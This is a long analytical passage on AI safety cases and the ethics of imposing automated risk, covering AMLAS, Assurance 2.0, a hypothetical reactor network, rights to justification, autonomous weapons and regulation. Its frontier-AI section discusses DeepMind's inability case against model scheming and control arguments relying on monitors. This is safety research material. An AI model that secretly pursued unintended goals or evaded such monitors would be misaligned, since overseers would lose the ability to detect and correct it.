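Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments make up the component's safety case. A failure at one stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detecting emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

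AMLAS is good at making engineers explain what a result means in practice. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that an image classifier gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than 0.06. The proof provides little evidence about whether the classifier works in rain.

The method takes the system's overall safety requirements as given, so the plant's operators could not use it to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. It also concentrates on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. The reactor's network could be one of these, but the six stages fit a general-purpose language model with thousands of possible uses much less well.

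### When the context is false

Every claim in a safety case holds only in the stated context. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car with a pedestrian detector that was trained and tested for daylight. Even if the test results are all correct, they don't show whether the detector works at night. AMLAS therefore requires engineers to write such assumptions down, monitor them in use and plan what happens if one fails. In this example, the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark.

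Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how an assumption about context can fail without anyone noticing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company reported that a misconfiguration connected some of the tests to the internet, although the instructions told the models they were in a simulation. A test of an AI's hacking skills is safe mainly because the AI cannot reach anything real. The rest of the safety argument depended on that isolation, whether or not anyone had written it down as a claim. Better evidence about the models' skills, or more careful scoring of the results, would not have made up for the open connection.

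A simple program could have tested the assumption before each run by trying to reach an outside address, and cancelled the run if it connected. The equivalent for the reactor would be a rule that the plant cannot load a new catalyst until someone has reviewed the safety case.

Context can also change without the operator's involvement. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a language model owned by another company, which may update it without notice. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes that organisations track the assumptions behind each decision so that they can withdraw the decision when an assumption fails. Dykstra also proposes that they make named people responsible for the doubts that remain.

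### Explanations as evidence

A safety case can also include the claim that people understand the system well enough. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and it has three branches:

- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that people need, and the explanation is faithful enough to the model.
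- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right place.
- The format is right. Those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli give the example of a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the different tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians normally work in the same two steps, so they can check the map against the scan. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's logic is transparent to clinicians even though nobody has interpreted either network.

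This is a better use of explanation than a heatmap because the map is a real step in the calculation and a clinician can check it. But the second network could still draw the wrong conclusion from a perfect map, and the reason would be hidden. The pattern is useful mainly because developers have to state who needs to understand what. The chemist at the reactor has no time to read anything during an emergency, so the branch about context would fail for her, though it might succeed for an engineer investigating a near miss the next day.

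Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call explanation a core scientific instrument for certifying AI systems, and want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to inspecting a structure, because it can show why a model behaves as it does, in addition to how it performed in past tests. Their proposed framework would compare explanations with known physics, examine how they change under extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

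Their strongest point is that a model that has learned the real physical mechanism is more likely to cope with rare events, which seldom appear in tests, than one that has learned a coincidence. But it is difficult to show which one a model has learned. They accept that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, but they rely heavily on SHAP, which made frequent errors in the faithfulness tests described earlier. Engineers can sometimes check the physics more directly. For example, if more coolant should never raise the network's estimate of danger, a verifier may be able to prove that it never does within a stated range, which would be stronger evidence than SHAP scores.

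*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) takes a position between these views, concluding that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". The reactor's tree supports this conclusion, because the transfer claim would be weaker without the explanation study, but the study alone would not support any of the numbers in the case.

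### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who wrote the BAE Systems case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

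In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the safety case method itself encourages confirmation bias. She warns that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead try to find out how the system could kill someone.

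Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the criticism. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They reply that a good case records the results of hazard analysis rather than replacing it, and that engineers should start it when development begins and update it until the system is retired. The Nimrod case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, when its writers had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer.

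This is a fair defence of the method as its experts describe it, but it is less reassuring to a regulator who has to judge the cases companies actually submit, because a company under pressure can produce a bad case that looks much like a good one. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and rename them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

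### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. They think external reviewers are a good defence, but note that reviewers usually arrive near the end, so they want to build doubt into every step.

One of their rules is that the subclaims should logically guarantee the claim above them, because a step that only makes the claim likely can hide a gap, such as a hazard nobody listed. Engineers must mark any gap they cannot close. Another rule is that engineers should search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They can go further and write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson asks for.

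They also ask whether evidence can tell a claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

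A good network that misses 1 in 5,000 emergencies has about a 74 per cent chance of passing all 1,500 simulated ones, while one that is only just unacceptable, missing slightly more than 1 in 500, has about a 5 per cent chance. The measure for this test is (0.74 − 0.05) / (0.74 + 0.05), or about 0.87. The shift chemist received a list of sensible factors. If a good network produces such a list 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 80 per cent of the time, the measure is only 0.06, because she would expect to see such a list either way.

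The percentages for the list are invented, and nobody would know the real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as low, medium and high instead of numbers. Even a rough judgement makes engineers ask how the evidence would look if they were wrong, a question nobody seems to have asked when writing the Nimrod case.

Their standard for finishing is that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain, but the engineers must know about them and have made a deliberate decision about each. A team can meet this standard only for doubts somebody has thought of, so the method still depends on its users' imagination.

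### Whether anybody understands the case

A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) argues that this can no longer be assumed. Automated tools, including language models, can produce long, consistent and well-formatted cases that no person fully understands. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. A manager may therefore sign a fluent document, wrongly believing that she understands it.

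Bloomfield wants organisations to document and assess understanding in its own right, and proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis sets out why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It covers the evidence, the simplifications in the models and the doubts that remain. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker sets out their own understanding so that others can challenge it. Reviewers might test the decision-maker by presenting a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, or by asking them to defend the case without an AI's help.

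*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) turned this into a more detailed procedure. The decision-maker must understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they are considering it instead of an alternative. They should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would change it, challenge it and revise it.

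A safety case also lists what is not understood and whether the decision depends on it. The reactor's manager doesn't have to know how the verifier works if she can say why she trusts the person who ran it and what would happen if the proof were wrong. But she should not sign if she doesn't know why the plant's staff trust its simulator.

Barrett and colleagues also search for "pathological coherence", where a case fits together only because someone has left out awkward facts or drawn the system's boundary too narrowly. A decision-maker who feels uneasy about a case should look for such omissions.

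A team tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. As a result, they changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. But the team included Bloomfield, who proposed the method, and they designed tests of personal understanding without giving them to anyone. Nobody has yet shown that managers who pass such tests make better decisions.

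The proposal fits well with the view that people can rely on opaque systems. The manager has to understand the argument for relying on the network, but not how the network calculates its output. The proposal also strengthens the financial regulators' idea of holding a named person accountable, since that person would have to show that they knew what they were approving.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

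Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began to take up safety cases in about 2024. Feakins and colleagues identify papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues as the foundation of this work. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since written templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers publish these frameworks voluntarily to explain how they will manage serious risks.

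Barrett and Fox's 2025 paper describes three main types of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but can be relied on not to. Inability arguments are the easiest to support with tests, but they stop being valid as models improve. The reactor's monitor is part of a control argument.

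Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case has two main steps:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
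- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to its results on test tasks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit but found that most of its context was missing. The case did not define severe harm or specify whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not make clear whether the company had used it to decide anything.

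The reviewers also challenged the first step. The case supports this step with the claim that human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

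The CrowdStrike example is strong because a saboteur could make a single bad change that looked like an accident. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

The second step is more robust, because it needs only one of the two abilities to be missing. If Google DeepMind were 90 per cent confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two doubts were independent, it could be 99 per cent confident in the step. But if it were 80 per cent confident in the first step, it could not be more than 80 per cent confident in the whole argument, and more tests of the model's stealth would not raise that limit.

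Anthropic's risk reports make a similar argument, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note in their August 2026 study that developers do not provide frontier-model safety cases that customers could include in their own safety cases. A plant that bought a language model to advise on shutdowns would have to assemble the safety evidence itself, with much less access to the model than the developer has.

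### Confidence in frontier cases

Methods for assessing confidence in these cases are still experimental. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined one small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks: the claim that, within seven days, monitors would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and the developer would take the model offline. This part had seven components, so assessors would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in the part as a whole. The full case is much larger, and the researchers doubt that anybody could reach such figures for claims about the future.

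One proposal is to get the individual probabilities from a panel of language models instead of the human experts whom safety engineers would normally consult. Other people could repeat the exercise and read the models' reasoning. However, repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

A simpler method is to count how many of the known defeaters the engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this count does not show how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. A team that has resolved nine out of ten might still have the most serious one left. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case tried weighing its evidence with measures like the one in Assurance 2.0. They found that the process made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the results were not directly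 useful.

This suggests that confidence figures are better for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to deploy. The reactor's engineers can put numbers on more of their case because they can count emergencies and measure temperatures, but their confidence in the simulator is still a judgement.

### Disagreement over the frontier approach

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the York tradition of safety engineering, think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In most frontier safety cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. They want AI developers to record what they did at each stage to reduce each hazard, from choosing the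 training data to monitoring the model after release.

The comparison with engines is only partly fair. An engine designer knows roughly what a thicker blade will do, but Lee and colleagues point out that people discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Its developers therefore often cannot predict the effect of a design decision and have to rely more on tests than an engine maker does. They can still record the decisions whose purpose is clear, such as removing information about biological weapons from the training data.

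Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases, because a proper one collects evidence about risks throughout development and stays open after release.

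Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable for a company that has already announced a launch date, because its staff will find it hard to conclude in a safety case that the model should not be released. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers should consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues dislike the idea because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, but this is a weak reason to reject it. The counter-case in Assurance 2.0 serves much the same purpose, and a separate team with no stake in the launch could write it.

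Reviewers can use a counter-case to dispute whether the evidence supports the top claim, but not whether the claim is strict enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to take the acceptable level of risk from existing systems, from standards or from the people involved. Frontier AI has few such standards. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide whether a harm is severe, but society has not defined severe harm. The reactor's managers chose the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the people living next to the plant may have had no say.

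## What is owed to the people put at risk

Suppose everyone accepts the plant's safety case, which concludes that the network and monitor together miss no more than 1 real emergency in 10,000. With one emergency a month, they would miss at most about one every 830 years on average. The company takes the profit, while 2,000 people live close enough for an explosion to kill them. These neighbours can accept the evidence and still ask who decided that 1 in 10,000 was good enough, and what entitles the company to impose the remaining risk on them.

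### How much risk is tolerable

One approach is to fix a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If a missed emergency would kill each neighbour with a probability of 1 in 20, a neighbour's yearly risk is

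12 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.00006,

or about 1 in 17,000, which is within the limit.

The Executive also has a guideline for disasters, under which it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. A missed emergency at the plant would kill about 100 people, and the yearly chance of one is about 1 in 830, six times the limit. To meet the guideline, the network and monitor could miss no more than 1 emergency in 60,000. The managers' target is therefore too lax for the neighbourhood as a whole, even though it is strict enough for each neighbour individually.

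Even a company that meets the limits must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a British court ruling from 1949, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second monitor would halve missed emergencies. The plant's expected toll is 0.12 deaths a year, so the monitor would prevent 0.06 deaths a year, or 1.2 over 20 years. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit £2.4 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means five times the benefit, the company must buy the monitor at any price up to £12 million. The law doesn't fix that multiple, so whoever chooses it largely determines how much the company must spend.

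A third approach compares the machine with people. Waymo defends its cars this way, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This test can be very easy to pass. If the chemist working alone would miss 1 emergency in 20, she would miss 500 times as many as the network and monitor, which still fail the guideline for disasters.

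Comparing totals can also hide who bears the risk. Imagine a city of a million people that replaces its human drivers with driverless cars.

| Group | People | Yearly deaths, human drivers | Yearly deaths, driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly travel by car | 800,000 | 80 | 25 |
| Mostly walk | 200,000 | 20 | 35 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 60 |

Deaths fall by 40 per cent overall but rise by 75 per cent among pedestrians. The cars therefore pass the comparison with human drivers, but they exceed the fixed limit on risk because a pedestrian's yearly risk of death rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700.

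The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that gives weight to the walkers' complaint. An arrangement must be justifiable to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it. The walkers could reasonably reject these cars if the operator could slow them down near pavements without much burden on anyone. Their case is much weaker if the only alternative is human driving, because returning to it would save 15 walkers a year but kill 55 people in cars.

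### A right to justification

Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions are owed a justification rather than an explanation. They start from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. In one of their examples, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

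Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think these methods cannot do so. A justification needs only normative reasons. They draw the comparison with an American appeal court, where the appeal judge reads the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether the reasons in it are sound. She doesn't try to find out whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police.

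Babic and colleagues apply this to a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom needs a moral argument about how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how many years of life it would add, and whether race played any part. A list of SHAP scores would not answer his complaint. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this queue.

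They don't think every output needs a justification. Demanding one for each trade by a high-frequency trading program, for example, would make no sense. The claim to a justification is strongest when decisions allocate scarce resources or have severe consequences, such as those on a battlefield. Having to justify a decision gives others something to challenge, makes a society stop and think, and shows respect to the person who loses out. They also warn that a justification can be a sort of opiate, given only to keep people quiet.

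This approach fits the reactor case fairly well. The company can give its neighbours one argument for using the network, covering the benefits, the alternatives and the limit. It does not have to account for each second the reactor keeps running.

But Babic and colleagues leave open which moral standard a justification must meet. They mention utilitarian reasons, which concern total harms and benefits, and rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as never considering a patient's race, and they expect the right mix to vary with context. In the city with driverless cars, both the 40 lives saved and the 15 extra deaths among walkers are normative reasons. A walker who asks for a justification wants to know why the first outweighs the second, and she can't get that answer from the theory.

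A justification written afterwards may also hide a faulty process. Suppose the algorithm put Tom low in the queue because of his postcode, and the hospital then notices that the available kidneys are a poor match for him. The hospital has a good reason for his place, but the algorithm will go on penalising people for where they live. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, but they call this an extreme exception. Such exceptions are less extreme in machine learning, because models often pick up features that should not count, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

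One of their examples supports this objection. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measurements miss illness in Black patients. Someone has to find out why the pattern arose before the justification can be judged. That is also an explanation, although it concerns the hospital's results and not the network's weights, so a right to justification seems to include a right to have someone investigate causes.

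### Knowing the rules and having a say in them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks what people need explanations for. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Her modern example is from Washington, DC, which used a complex, secret model to decide which teachers to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

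Vredenburgh thinks Josef K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, which she divides into three abilities. People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests before the rules are set, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others have authority over them.

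The explanations she demands are modest. Decision-makers must state the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, and give general information about how people can get a better result. They should also fund experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare, because most people have no time to study every institution that affects them. She doesn't think accountability usually requires explaining the motives behind a particular decision, so her view is closer to that of Babic and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest.

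Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme shows how much people can learn from a system's general rule. The government's algorithm spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The benefits they had properly claimed while out of work then looked like overpayments, and the system sent them a debt notice. Once the public knew the method, people could challenge their notices without a separate explanation for each one.

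When stakes are high and a decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. This has little force at the reactor, because the network judges temperatures and pressures, not the neighbours, who have no rule to obey and nothing to gain by behaving differently. Her point about having a say does apply. She observes that American agencies must publish a proposed rule and their reasons before asking for comments, since people can say little that is useful about a proposal without knowing the reasons for it. The neighbours would likewise need to know the limit of 1 in 10,000, how many deaths the company expects from a missed emergency, and why it rejected a stricter limit.

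### Legitimate authority

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that good results do not settle who may exercise power. Even if a wise and kind dictator made excellent decisions, his subjects would still have a good reason to overthrow him. Lazar holds that anyone who governs others must use power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to decide. The kind of justification Babic and colleagues describe mostly addresses the first of these requirements.

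Lazar argues that procedure and authority both depend on publicity, which means citizens must be able to check them. He considers a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. He may be a real warden, but he cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town failed to give its wardens authority because it appointed them in secret.

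Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. If an unauthorised official makes the right decision about someone, that person may have no complaint, but everyone else does. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen check which rules applied, what evidence counted, whether similar cases were treated alike and who was responsible, but it doesn't need to describe the model's calculations.

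He also considers London's argument for using effective treatments that nobody can explain. He accepts it in medicine but says it depends on three features: doctors can measure results in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. The reactor only partly has the first feature, because its tests rely on a simulator. It may lack the other two, because the company earns money whenever the reactor runs and the neighbours mostly do not.

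Lazar's argument covers power that governs people, and it is a stretch to say that a chemical plant governs its neighbours. The argument fits much better when applied to the public body that sets the limit and allows the plant to operate. If that body has a mandate, publishes its reasons and answers to voters, its decision is a better justification for the risk than the company's own opinion that the risk is worth taking.

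### Contesting a single decision

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Buijsman argues that publishing a system's goals, data, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but not to its decisions in their own cases. A claimant may agree with every fact in her file but think that the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. To challenge that conclusion, she has to know how the system reached it.

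He considers a proposal that avoids this, in which people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and the institution must show that its own is better. He objects that with an opaque system nobody knows exactly where the present line is. Even if another system would have given the claimant what she wanted, she would still have to show what the present one got wrong to justify switching.

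Vredenburgh's Robodebt example understates this point. Robodebt had one crude error that affected everyone in the same way, so publishing the rule was enough. A neural network can decide most cases correctly but get one wrong because of an unusual combination of facts in that person's file.

### Judging the outcomes instead

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that people can have the explanations these arguments would entitle them to. She takes an explanation to identify something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person asking. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that her short borrowing history made the difference. The applicant could then ask why her history mattered. It might indicate how responsibly she borrows, or only whether she is rich, which would be a much less fair reason to reject her.

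Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to such answers:

- Nobody may be able to extract the factors that made the difference from a complex system.
- The question of why a factor mattered asks for a reason, and a machine may not have reasons. She compares it to asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you.
- Companies would have to reveal far more than anybody ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries, so the case for the right must be strong enough to outweigh a very large burden.

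She recommends judging automated decisions by their effects. If a system keeps favouring the rich or hampering social mobility, that is reason enough to act, however the system works internally. Karlan and Kugelberg are also sceptical. According to a 2025 summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

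The first two obstacles are objections to explaining a network's calculation. They are much weaker objections to what Vredenburgh and Lazar mostly want, which is an explanation of the rules and reasons of the institution that uses the network, since institutions do have reasons. Taylor replies that companies often keep those secret too, but a law can require companies to disclose them. She also admits that it is unclear how well studying outcomes would protect a person's control over her own life. For example, the applicant with the short borrowing history would learn how the bank treats people like her, but still not know what to do about her own application.

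Outcomes are an even worse guide to the policy at the reactor, because the neighbours cannot wait for explosions before judging it. They could instead ask the company to publish how many near misses it has had.

### When nobody can undo the harm

The reactor's neighbours must be able to contest the decision before it is made, because an explosion can't be reversed and would kill the people with the best grounds for appeal. By contrast, a bank can reverse a loan refusal, and a hospital can move Tom up the queue while he is still alive. The neighbours could challenge the limit, the list of dangers the engineers considered, and any plan to restart the network after a near miss. They could also submit defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. For example, a retired operator living nearby might remember that residue once blocked both thermometers, which would undermine the claim that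 the monitor's sensor is independent.

Prior consent would be a better answer if the company could get it. A patient can accept the risk of an operation, and a worker can accept a dangerous job for higher pay, if they understand the danger and have a real alternative. Consent from a neighbourhood is much harder to get. If each of the 2,000 neighbours were 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them would is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. Requiring unanimity would block nearly every plant, railway and airport. Someone who stays because she can't afford to move hasn't consented. Lazar points out that people can also withdraw consent, so the company would have to ask again after it retrained the network or changed the catalyst.

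Public deliberation doesn't need everyone to agree, which makes it practical but also lets a majority impose a risk on a minority. If a city of 200,000 wants the jobs at a plant, the 2,000 people who live near it have only 1 per cent of the votes. A fair procedure would have to give them more than a vote, for example a limit on individual risk that the majority cannot trade away, and money for their own experts, as Vredenburgh suggests.

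Compensation cannot help the dead, but it can support their families, and a company that must pay for every death has a reason to prevent deaths. The company could also pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At £2 million per death, a neighbour's yearly risk of death of 0.00006 comes to £120. Many people might take the money. But someone who has no chance to refuse the payment has not agreed to the risk, and a rich company could pay instead of making the plant safer.

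These measures work best together, with public deliberation to set the limit on risk, protection for the people nearest, and compensation if people are harmed. They give the neighbours less than a right of appeal would, which is a reason to require a lower risk where no appeal is possible.

### Decisions that machines should not make

Everything so far assumes that enough evidence and a fair procedure could justify handing a decision to an AI. Some writers deny this for certain decisions. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the two sides of the legal debate humanists and machinists. Humanists defend a right to a human decision, often arguing that machines cannot give the explanation a decision requires. Machinists reply that people have a right only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more cautious and argue that institutions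 already rely too eagerly on algorithms for decisions about people.

Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025) that people should settle which outputs to delegate before they worry about how to control the machine. He would not delegate evaluations, such as the judgement that a job applicant is unsuitable. An abstract for a talk at Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research centre, draws the same line and would restrict machines to descriptions. Robbins gives four reasons:

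- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- A machine that evaluates could change people's values, and machines should not be in a position to do that.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which present AI cannot provide.

The last reason is partly out of date, since language models now readily list considerations, though the list may not match what produced the answer. The first reason is stronger, because testers can check whether a model agrees with a panel of experts about who deserves a kidney, but that agreement doesn't show the panel was right. Only the second and third reasons rule out delegation on principle, because they would still apply however good the evidence became. A machinist could answer that a hospital which adopts a points formula after public debate has made the evaluation itself,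 and that the machine only applies it.

The reactor's network passes, or nearly passes, Robbins's test because it only describes the world. It estimates how likely the reactor is to run out of control, and people decide how bad an explosion would be. By the same test, no machine should choose the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action are the most disputed case. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Unlike recognising a tank, which is a matter of description, judging harm to be excessive is the kind of evaluation Robbins would reserve for people. Opponents of these weapons add that a person should bear the moral weight of deciding to kill, and that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death when no one made the decision.

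The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that machines feel no fear or desire for revenge, so they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If they did, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. Few people object to those guns, which suggests that much of the objection is to killing people rather than to autonomy itself.

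The case against delegating nuclear launch is stronger and does not depend on what machines can evaluate. Unlike the automatic action at the reactor, which is the safe one, an automatic launch would be catastrophic. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches, and an automatic system that followed the sensors might have started a war. Nobody can build up a track record for such a system, and real attacks would differ from simulated ones in ways no one can check.

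In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop an automated response, arguing that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. But a country can also deal with short warning times by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as those on submarines, so that nobody has to decide in minutes.

### What states have accepted

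In late 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, although the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding one by 2026. The general laws of war apply to these weapons, as to all others. Government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block agreement. Their mandate ran up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Many of the states involved favoured banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest.

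In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging progress on the issue of autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. China, which abstained, has said it favours a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. American policy, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack.

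Nuclear-armed states have gone further on launch decisions, though only in political statements. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. These commitments do not stop a state from using AI to interpret the warnings its leaders see, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little to go on except that interpretation.

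## What regulators require before and after approval

In most dangerous industries, a company can't decide on its own that its safety case is good enough. The operator of a large chemical site in the European Union must send the authorities a safety report that describes the possible major accidents and how the operator prevents them. The reactor's neural network would belong in this report, but chemical inspectors have little official guidance on judging one. Regulators in several other industries have begun to write such guidance.

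### Aviation

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software must trace their code back to written requirements. They can't do this with a neural network, because its individual weights don't correspond to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance, which it set out in a 2024 concept paper. Applicants define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, document the training, and test the network on data not used in training. They test it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The method resembles AMLAS, but here a regulator examines the results and can refuse approval.

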